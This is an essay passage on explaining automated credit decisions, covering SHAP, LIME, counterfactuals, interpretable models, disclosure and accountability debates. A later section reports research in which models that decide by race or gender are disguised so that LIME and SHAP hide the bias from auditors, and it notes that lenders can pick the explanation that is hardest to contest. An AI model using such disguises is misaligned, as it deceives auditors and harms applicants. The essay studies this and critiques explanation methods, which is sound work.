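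Such a developer can treat the fitted line as evidence about the model, but a refused applicant needs someone to interpret it. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends treating these approximations as tools people can use to derive explanatory statements, not as explanations in themselves.

### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to divide a model's output among its inputs, and called the result SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP is a form of feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to a single output.

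The calculation starts from the average score and reveals the applicant's data one input at a time, recording how much each step moves the expected score. The order can matter. Suppose a lender takes off one point only from people who have both missed payments and a short time in the job, and compares the applicant with someone who has neither. If the missed payments come first, they change nothing and the short time in the job takes the whole blame. If the order is reversed, so is the blame. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order, which here assigns half a point to each. For an input i among M inputs, the contribution is

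φᵢ = sum over sets S of other inputs of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here f(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, the fraction is one third when i comes first, one sixth for each of the two ways i can come second, and one third when i comes last.

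For a formula that only adds up weighted inputs, the order makes no difference. If the inputs are also independent of each other, each contribution is simply the weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average customer earns 40,000 euros, has 0.5 missed payments and has spent five years in the job. The average score is then 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the contributions are:

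- income: 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5
- missed payments: −1.0 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.5
- years in job: 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2

Together they come to −2.2, which takes the average score of 1.5 down to the applicant's −0.7.

Lundberg and Lee call this exact match local accuracy. They also require that an absent input receives no credit, and that an input's contribution never falls when the model changes in a way that makes the input matter as much or more. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME is one of these methods, and it produces Shapley values when the altered cases are weighted in a particular way. This gives programs a way to estimate the contributions, which quickly become impossible to calculate exactly as the number of inputs grows. The 291 conventional features in Nubank's credit model alone would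 form 2²⁹¹ sets, a number with 88 digits.

### The comparison group can change the main reason

The proof of uniqueness does not settle what should replace the inputs that are still hidden. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that there are several options, which can produce very different contributions for the same model. In the example, each hidden input was set to its average across all customers. The lender could instead compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose this group averages 46,000 euros in income, 1.7 missed payments and one year in the job.

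| Input | Applicant | Average of all customers | Contribution | Average of narrow passes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 30 | 40 | −0.5 | 46 | −0.8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Score | −0.7 | 1.5 | −2.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

Income is now the main reason for the refusal, and time in the job now counts in the applicant's favour. Both columns of contributions are arithmetically correct, but one compares the applicant with a typical customer and the other with people who narrowly got the loan.

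US regulators have long accepted both comparisons. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, usually no more than four. As Barocas and colleagues report, the 1985 official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to find them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. For a simple points formula, these are the same subtractions as in the table. A lender could therefore give either missed payments or income as the leading reason, and cite the commentary in its defense.

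A more realistic test gives a similar result. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The late payments contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories.

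*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that a list of contributions also doesn't tell applicants how to overcome a refusal, and that readers can't interpret the list without knowing the comparison group. Lenders could remove much of the ambiguity with little effort by naming the group in their letters. Barocas and colleagues make the broader demand that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations.

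### Why lawyers and firms liked the idea

Research on explaining AI began in the 1970s. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates the field's revival to 2016. Researchers needed tools for neural networks, industrial customers wanted systems they could certify as safe, and the European Union had just adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which drew attention to explanation as a legal requirement.

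The new methods appealed to lawyers because they produced familiar kinds of statements. Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but argued that counterfactuals would exceed what it did require. For example, a person who learns that they were refused a loan because of a low income can check the income on file and contest the decision if that figure is wrong. Otherwise, they might have to search through everything the lender holds about them.

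Firms had a different reason to be interested, because a statement about 14,000 euros of income contains no code, weights or other customers' data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues and Wachter and colleagues both present this as an answer to the trade-secret objection. European courts have since considered how far trade secrets can limit an explanation. Barocas and colleagues list other attractions for firms, which could use models of any complexity, limit people's ability to game them, generate the letters automatically and apparently comply with the law in both the United States and Europe.

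The protection for trade secrets weakens as explanations become more helpful. An applicant who learns that either 14,000 euros more income or seven more years in the job would be just enough can work out that the lender treats a year in the job as equal to 2,000 euros of income. A few more such statements would reveal the whole cut-off. A large network would take far more questions, but Barocas and colleagues warn that varied sets of counterfactuals, or tools that let people try out changes, could still disclose enough for someone to reconstruct a model. Wachter and colleagues partly agree, since they expect secrets to be safe only if there are reasonable limits on how many counterfactuals an organisation must provide. The trade-secret argument is therefore strongest when an applicant receives only one explanation, although several would be more useful to the applicant.

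### Limits that the proponents acknowledge

Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect explanation to be easiest when legislators or regulators list the relevant factors in advance. In a lawsuit, the parties often discover which factors matter only after the decision has been made. A human witness can answer a new question, but a system may lack the necessary data. If a lender never recorded its customers' ages, it is hard to tell whether some combination of other inputs acted as a substitute for age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree on an acceptable stand-in for the missing data, or that a court could draw conclusions against the side that should have kept better records.

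An applicant can understand income as a reason for a decision, but not the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Engineers can train a system to translate pixels into concepts such as a street sign, though this usually takes a lot of data labelled with the concept. Even then, it can be hard to test whether a different input would have changed the decision. To show that a security camera does not discriminate by gender, someone would need two faces that differ only in gender. Wachter and colleagues report that changes to an image that people can barely see are often enough to alter a network's answer. They say that counterfactual explanations will not be reliable for images until researchers can better describe what makes an altered picture realistic.

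Even when a lender leaves out protected traits such as race and gender, a model can reconstruct them from other data. Shopping habits, for instance, can indicate age, gender and social status. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that organisations must collect the sensitive traits to test for such proxies, under rules that prevent any other use. Individual explanations offer little reassurance. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that mentions race shows that the decision depended on it, but one that omits race does not show that the decision was independent of it.

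### What is in use now

Shapley values are widely used in UK finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some method of explaining it. The most popular methods were feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence, at 72%, and Shapley values, at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods. These figures cover what firms use internally, and customers may never see the results. Only 34% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they completely understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built some of it.

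Researchers are still improving the methods for explaining credit decisions. Sudjianto and Burakov (October 2026) use Shapley values to compare refused applicants with people who passed. They work with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and were the most common type of model in the British survey, at 32% of all uses. They treat a customer's credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used as a single input, because changing one without the others would create a customer who could not exist.

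Counterfactuals remain an active research subject, but the British survey did not single out either them or LIME as popular. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual, three of them new, and shows that they are generally intractable to compute except in restricted settings. Wachter and colleagues had described their counterfactuals as easy to compute, but they accepted a good approximate answer from a standard search program. The five types fall into two groups, necessary reasons, which are short and informative but do not always exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. A lender that used sufficient reasons would again have to choose which ones to put in the letter.

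## What do critics of the turn to explanation propose instead?

Critics of the turn to explanation distrust, among other things, the discretion it gives organisations. A lender that explains its own refusals, for example, chooses the method, the comparison group and the reasons included in the refusal letter. Some critics want organisations to disclose more, or to use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Others propose audits, legal justification, or making someone answerable for the result. Most of these proposals still depend partly on individual explanations.

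### Restoring disclosure

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) contrast disclosure with what they call communication. Disclosure means releasing documents, data or code so that outsiders can draw their own conclusions. In communication, the institution keeps that material and tells outsiders about it. Its account may be easier to follow, but the party under scrutiny wrote it, and outsiders have nothing to check it against. The European Central Bank once argued for this approach. Under pressure to be more open, it resisted giving access to raw information and said that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it.

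Busuioc and colleagues see explanations of AI decisions as communication of this kind. The firm that built a model is usually the one that explains it, so it can choose the version that suits it. Computer scientists have also shown that a firm can rig its explanations to hide bias from auditors. Explanations give firms a further argument for secrecy, because they make opening the system look unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and colleagues counted the protection of trade secrets as an advantage of explanation, but Busuioc and colleagues see it as a reason for distrust.

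They grant that most people cannot understand disclosed code, but point out that journalists, academics and campaign groups can act as "fire alarms", alerting courts, parliaments and regulators to problems. If a model is secret, these groups have to reconstruct it from the outside. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported racial bias. Journalists and computer scientists have tried repeatedly since, but Busuioc and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether COMPAS is biased without the actual model.

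Their remedies mainly concern public authorities. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some wrongly accused families went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care, while officials reportedly defended decisions "because the algorithm said so". Busuioc and colleagues want authorities to have their own disclosure duties, which should push them to demand openness from suppliers. An authority could require suppliers by contract to give up proprietary protection, buy a model outright instead of leasing it, or build one itself. If it cannot avoid an opaque model, it should at least publish the source code.

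The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg extend this suspicion to private firms in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests and knows more. They treat a lender as an agent of the public because consumer and anti-discrimination law give it duties to the public. The lender may spend too little on preventing wrongful refusals, since much of the harm falls on the refused applicants, and may then resist disclosure that would reveal this. Regulators should therefore not accept its claims about gaming or trade secrets without scrutiny. The case for secrecy is even weaker when a public agency commissions a system, because the contract already pays for the development.

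A defender of explanation can reply that disclosing a large network still gives the applicant no reason for the refusal. Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure is not sufficient, and they do not want to abolish accessible explanations. Their most convincing complaint is that nobody checks these explanations. An auditor with access to the model could check one by rerunning the applicant's case with one fewer missed payment. But confidential access would not satisfy Busuioc and colleagues, who criticised the draft EU AI Act because it let regulators obtain source code but restricted what they could share with parliaments, courts or the press.

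### Using models that need no separate explanation

Publishing the four-number loan formula comes close to explaining the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models of this kind whenever the stakes are high. Researchers' "explanation" of a black box is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use it in place of the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

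Even an accurate imitation of a model may give the wrong reasons for its predictions. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a defendant would wrongly conclude that the original prediction was based on race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of error when it inferred from its own imitation of COMPAS that the original depended on race. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

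Rudin's alternative to COMPAS uses only age, sex and number of prior offences. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of those factors, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

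A learning algorithm called CORELS produced these three rules. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

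Simple models also make it easier to take account of facts that are not in the database. Suppose a loan officer knows that the applicant missed both payments during a stay in hospital. The officer can see from the formula that the missed payments lowered the score by 2.0 points, and can decide how much of that to disregard. The officer can't tell from a network's score how much the missed payments affected it.

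Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build, that firms which charge for each prediction could lose their profits, and that an overly broad rule might drive industry away from useful work.

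### Does accuracy suffer?

Defenders of complex models usually argue that simpler ones predict less well. The US defence research agency DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a graph in its call for research on explainable AI, but Rudin notes that the graph had no units and no data behind it. Rudin disputes the trade-off mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as the entries on a loan application. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the predictive performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained more from interpreting the results, which helped them find faults in the data that they could correct.

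Research on credit scoring gives some support to the other side. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 comparison of 41 methods found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points on AUC. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, so guesswork scores 50. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also lists a form of gradient boosting among the best black-box methods for credit scoring. Regulated retail lenders still mostly use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the loan formula does.

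Newer interpretable models have narrowed the accuracy gap with black boxes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that bases each prediction on a weighted average of past cases and lets the user inspect the weights. Over 55 datasets it averaged 82.87% accuracy, against 83.33% for the strongest version of the black box it came from, and their rankings did not differ significantly. In *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network equalled the black boxes on some datasets and came slightly behind two tree-based methods on another. Some of these models are only partly interpretable. The one that averages past cases uses a neural network to determine which cases are similar, so a loan applicant could see which earlier borrowers counted most, but not easily why.

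The loss of accuracy therefore seems to be small on average for data in tables, but a lender needs to know what it would lose on its own data. Nubank's improvement, for example, would look minor in a benchmark but was large by the bank's own standards. It is also hard to know in advance which simple model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data gave little guidance. A lender therefore has to try several, and Rudin's reporting rule would require it to do so and publish the results.

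People still need individual explanations even when a model is easy to follow, as the complaints about SCHUFA's additive score show. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) similarly reports that, in a study of real policy problems, interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. The main advantage of Rudin's approach is that the lender can read the explanation off the model itself instead of approximating it.

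### Judging systems by their results

Applicants can miss a pattern in a lender's refusals even when every refusal letter is truthful. Suppose that in one district a lender refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and in another it refuses 150. Everyone it refuses gets an accurate letter about missed payments, but no applicant could discover the difference between the districts from their own letter.

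In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation leaves each person to notice that something is wrong, ask for reasons and pursue a complaint, and does little about harm to groups. They feared that the search for such a right would encourage a "transparency fallacy". They saw more promise in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's impact on people's data rights and having the system certified.

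Cofone and Strandburg suggest that such scrutiny could begin with an error profile, in which an organisation publishes how often it makes each type of mistake and how the mistakes are distributed across groups. Officials who decide whether to detain defendants may worry more about releasing someone who reoffends than about detaining someone unnecessarily, because the public notices only the first mistake. A lender has a similar reason to guard against bad loans more carefully than against wrongful refusals. If the profile showed a marked imbalance between types of error or between social groups, the law would presume that the organisation must disclose more, unless it could justify the pattern. Publishing error rates would not reveal any code or help applicants game the system.

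Lenders would struggle to calculate half of this profile because they rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Where error rates are missing, Cofone and Strandburg would compare how often each group gets a favourable decision. This comparison is weaker evidence, since approval rates can differ for legitimate reasons such as income, but it may be enough to start an inquiry.

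Audits can also miss an injustice to one person. Suppose a credit bureau has put someone else's missed payments on the applicant's file. Statistics on thousands of decisions will not reveal the error, and an auditor might reasonably conclude that the model is accurate and fair. A letter that mentions two missed payments would alert the applicant. Auditors may also have interests of their own, and Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to who funds their work.

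### Demanding a justification

An applicant may still think a refusal was wrong even when the record is correct. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes how a decision-maker arrived at a result (the context of discovery) from the reasons offered in support of it (the context of justification). Intuition or bias may influence a judge, but the written judgment must rest on facts and law. Technical explanations of AI belong to the context of discovery. Górski argues that consumers can do little with them, and that on their own they are a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies with the law but the consumer gains nothing of substance.

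For Górski, a justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in a logical argument. Polish courts rarely depart from the opinions of expert witnesses, but a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank likewise should not justify a decision merely by citing a credit score. Disclosing the source code, weights and training data would not be enough either, because somebody would still have to relate them to the consumer's situation.

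In the loan example, nobody disputes that the missed payments decided the case, but the lender must also justify letting them decide it. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. The lender would need to show that the applicant missed the payments, that this matters for a loan of this size and length, and that each missed payment deserves as much weight as 20,000 euros of income. The applicant might reply that the sums were tiny, or that a fault at the bank caused the delay. The formula treats all missed payments alike, so explaining it cannot settle the argument.

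Statistics can help determine how much weight a characteristic should carry. Sudjianto and Burakov separate what a characteristic contributes to a score from the information it adds about default. They measure that information by comparing the odds of default with and without knowledge of the characteristic, given the rest of the credit record. If missed payments added little to what the lender already knew, giving them a heavy weight would be hard to defend, even if the lender explained it accurately. Evidence that they added a lot would support the weight, but using a characteristic can be unlawful even when it predicts default.

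One of Górski's examples shows why justification cannot replace explanation. A rejected applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan if they had been 50 or younger. This explanation gives the applicant evidence of age discrimination, though it does not justify the refusal. If the lender owed only a justification, it could refuse people because of their age and send them persuasive letters citing missed payments instead. Górski proposes a right to both technical explanation and legal justification, which is more defensible than a right to justification alone. Górski also suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, using logical rules to guard against invented facts. These drafts could be convincing even when they were wrong about the cause of the refusal, so someone would have to check them against the model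 used to make the decision.

### Making someone answer

A lender may ignore a duty to justify its decisions if it faces no consequences for doing so. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue that transparency, explanation and similar ideals have little practical effect unless someone can hold an organisation to account for neglecting them. Drawing on work by Bovens and others, they ask who is accountable, to whom, for what, by what standard, how and why. They start with "why" because the purpose of accountability influences the other answers. If an applicant wants compensation for discrimination, the lender must answer to a court, and legal rules determine which documents it has to produce. If the aim is to prevent the same mistake in future, the lender's managers may need a detailed technical account from the people who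 built or chose the model.

Williams and colleagues also contrast information that an organisation supplies with information that others can demand. A lender chooses what to put in a letter of explanation and may leave out something important. Williams and colleagues use "reviewability" to mean arrangements that let people obtain what they need to assess a system for themselves. Reviewability partly answers Busuioc and colleagues' objection that the party under scrutiny controls the account.

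Accountability can still fail in familiar ways. Williams and colleagues cite Helen Nissenbaum, who observed that people accept software faults as inevitable and blame the computer, and that software producers deny responsibility and leave it to their customers. The Dutch officials who said the algorithm had decided were using the computer as a scapegoat. Williams and colleagues also borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. A loan officer who has to sign refusals from a model they cannot inspect is in this position.

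Defenders of explanation can accept nearly all of this, because people often need to know the reason for a decision before they can tell whether to complain. Williams and colleagues quote a 1994 English judgment that reasons may "alert the recipient to a justiciable flaw in the process". They also recognise that explaining a decision to someone can be a form of respect, even if it changes nothing. Under accountability, a court or regulator with the power to punish a lender still has to decide what counts as a good enough explanation.

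### Should machines owe more explanation than people?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues would hold machines, for now, to the standard that applies to people, but people are not very transparent. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant may sincerely believe that missed payments were the reason for the refusal. John Zerilli and colleagues reviewed evidence of such problems in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worried that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. In their view, explanations of algorithmic decisions should resemble the reasons people give for their actions and need not describe the system's inner structure.

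Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in a reply, *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*. They argue that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people, and apply the argument to automated transport.

In lending, there are specific reasons to ask more of a machine than of a loan officer. A badly chosen weight in a model affects every applicant, while a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants that officer sees. A model also allows better evidence, because the lender can store it and rerun a case with one fact changed, which is impossible with a loan officer. Human discretion remains under automation, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that it moves to the people who design or buy the system. Amazon, for example, trained a CV-screening tool on its own past hiring data, and the tool disadvantaged women.

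These differences justify asking a lender for more evidence about its data, tests and choice of model, but they do not require a more technical letter to the applicant. The applicant may be best served by the kind of reasons a conscientious loan officer would give. A stricter standard for machines can also backfire if organisations respond by leaving decisions to people who are less accurate and no easier to question.

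## Are explanations faithful, and do they help people?

A letter explaining why a loan was refused may be unfaithful, for instance by giving income as the main reason when the model relied mostly on missed payments. Even a faithful explanation may not help the applicant correct a mistake, challenge the refusal or do better next time. Anyone can check an explanation of the four-number loan formula by doing the arithmetic. Explanations of neural networks can't be checked this way, so researchers have had to test explanation methods indirectly, for example by damaging a network and seeing whether the explanations change.

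### Pictures that look right

An early test of whether explanations are faithful involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image-recognition network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that such a map should change when the network does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. GradCAM passed the test, and so did the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output.

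Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so the networks could memorise their training examples but could not learn what any object looks like. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. A simple edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produced very similar images. Guided Backpropagation's map of a bird picture would look much the same for a network that recognised nothing, so someone who sees the bird's outline highlighted may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird.

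*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of such tests depends on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some purposes, but looking plausible is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Explanations of models trained on tabular data can be just as misleading. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a model on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

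### Methods that disagree about the same case

Many data scientists apply several explanation methods to the same prediction and hope that the results agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal that a past bankruptcy had made more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

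Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One test used a neural network that assessed criminal defendants from seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, inputs that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top-ranked words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both divided the picture into large patches.

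Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how to choose between them, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's data, while SHAP compares the applicant with an average. An applicant whose income is far below average may therefore get a large SHAP contribution for income even if a small pay rise wouldn't change the score. But an applicant who reads only "main reason: income" can't tell which of these the lender measured.

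More recent work has not settled on a best method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare data scientists from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for data in tables, found that none was best in every setting. It warns that people who choose a method by reputation risk getting plausible but inaccurate explanations, which could harm anyone who relies on them to contest a decision.

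### What attributions cannot show

Some of these problems are mathematical, so better software cannot remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the average score, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would have had on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method popular for neural networks.

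SHAP can give the same explanation for two models that respond in opposite ways to the same change. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. At both, the average score is 1.5, and an applicant who earns 30,000 euros scores −0.7. SHAP contributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income gets a contribution of −2.2 in both cases. The score rises steadily with income at the first lender, but at the second it dips between 30,000 and 35,000 euros before it starts to rise. A pay rise of 2,000 euros would therefore raise the applicant's score at the first lender and lower it at the second.

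Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for any reasonably flexible type of model, which includes neural networks. Suppose a person sees only the attribution and has to say whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Let sensitivity be the chance that the person recognises a model whose score would fall, and specificity the chance that they recognise one whose score would rise, each measured on the least favourable model. Then

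specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. Without further assumptions about the model, nobody can guarantee that the attribution will do better than random guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for the models that lenders use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran tests on standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each and checking the explanations of 20 cases per network against the network's real behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing at showing whether to increase or decrease an input. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

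The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the loan formula. Income contributed −0.5 to the applicant's score because the applicant earned 10,000 euros less than average, and dividing the contribution by that difference gives the weight of 0.05 per 1,000 euros. For more flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. If an applicant asks whether a higher income would help, the lender can enter a higher income and see.

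Closely related inputs cause a different problem. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, carry much of the same information. Training can produce equally accurate models that rely mainly on either one, and which model the lender gets may depend on the random numbers used during training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, with every input in order. If two equally good models rank income and the debt ratio in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete.

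Caraker and colleagues found that rankings of inputs by importance were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, a lender retrains the same model 20 times on the same data, and SHAP ranks income first in about half of the resulting models and the debt ratio first in the rest. SHAP may describe each of the 20 models correctly. Their theorem is about the importance of inputs across a whole model, but they point out that the main reason given in a refusal letter could change too.

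Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models makes reversals in the ranking of inputs rare and shows equally important inputs as tied. But the average describes a family of models, while a loan refusal comes from only one of them. A lender that sends averaged reasons may therefore be giving the applicant a stable but false explanation of the decision.

Explanations that group related inputs are less specific but may be more faithful. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, attributions to individual inputs fail even for very simple functions, and shows that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. Sudjianto and Burakov's credit method already groups some inputs. "Your income and debts taken together" is a vaguer reason than "your income", but it is more likely to stay the same when the model is retrained.

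### When the lender has something to hide

So far the errors have been accidental, but a lender can also mislead on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided purely by race or gender and then disguised them. They used data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. With the simplest disguise, LIME ranked a harmless input first for every defendant and community tested, and for 91% of the loan applicants. The same disguise removed race or gender from first place in SHAP's rankings in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. A more elaborate disguise did so in only 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets where they tried it.

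The models built to deceive LIME made exactly the same decisions about real people as the openly biased originals. Those built to deceive SHAP matched the originals in 75% to 91% of cases. An auditor who compared the approval rates of men and women, without using the explanations, would therefore have had a good chance of finding the bias.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender does not need to cheat so crudely. They distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the best explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A developer looking for faults in a model is in a cooperative setting, but a bank that must explain a refusal to someone who might sue is in an adversarial one and has a reason to choose whichever explanation is hardest to contest. Repeated dealings can give people a reason to be truthful, because others will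 eventually catch their lies, but a refused applicant may never deal with the bank again.

The bank can choose from many explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person in the German loan data. Regulators could narrow the choice by prescribing a single explanation procedure, but the bank would still choose the model, which can also change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes data, and the models agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even for a patient on whom the models agreed, the SHAP explanations differed.

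This shows that banks have a motive and an opportunity to mislead, but not how often they do. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give the operator of a black box any discretion has to forbid the black box. They also doubt that inspecting the explanations would help much, because an examiner with enough access to check them properly could test the decisions directly.

Faithfulness can also be a legal requirement. US credit rules require the reasons lenders give for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*). In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, warned lenders that explanations from approximate models might not be accurate enough.

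In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose largely giving up on such approximations. They agree with Rudin that a second model cannot be completely faithful to a black box, and want experts to verify a system's outputs instead. Their argument is strong against a second model that imitates the first, but weaker against a counterfactual such as "With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan", which can be checked by running the lender's model once. A true counterfactual may still be badly chosen, as the hundred alternatives for each German applicant suggest.

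### Reasons written by language models

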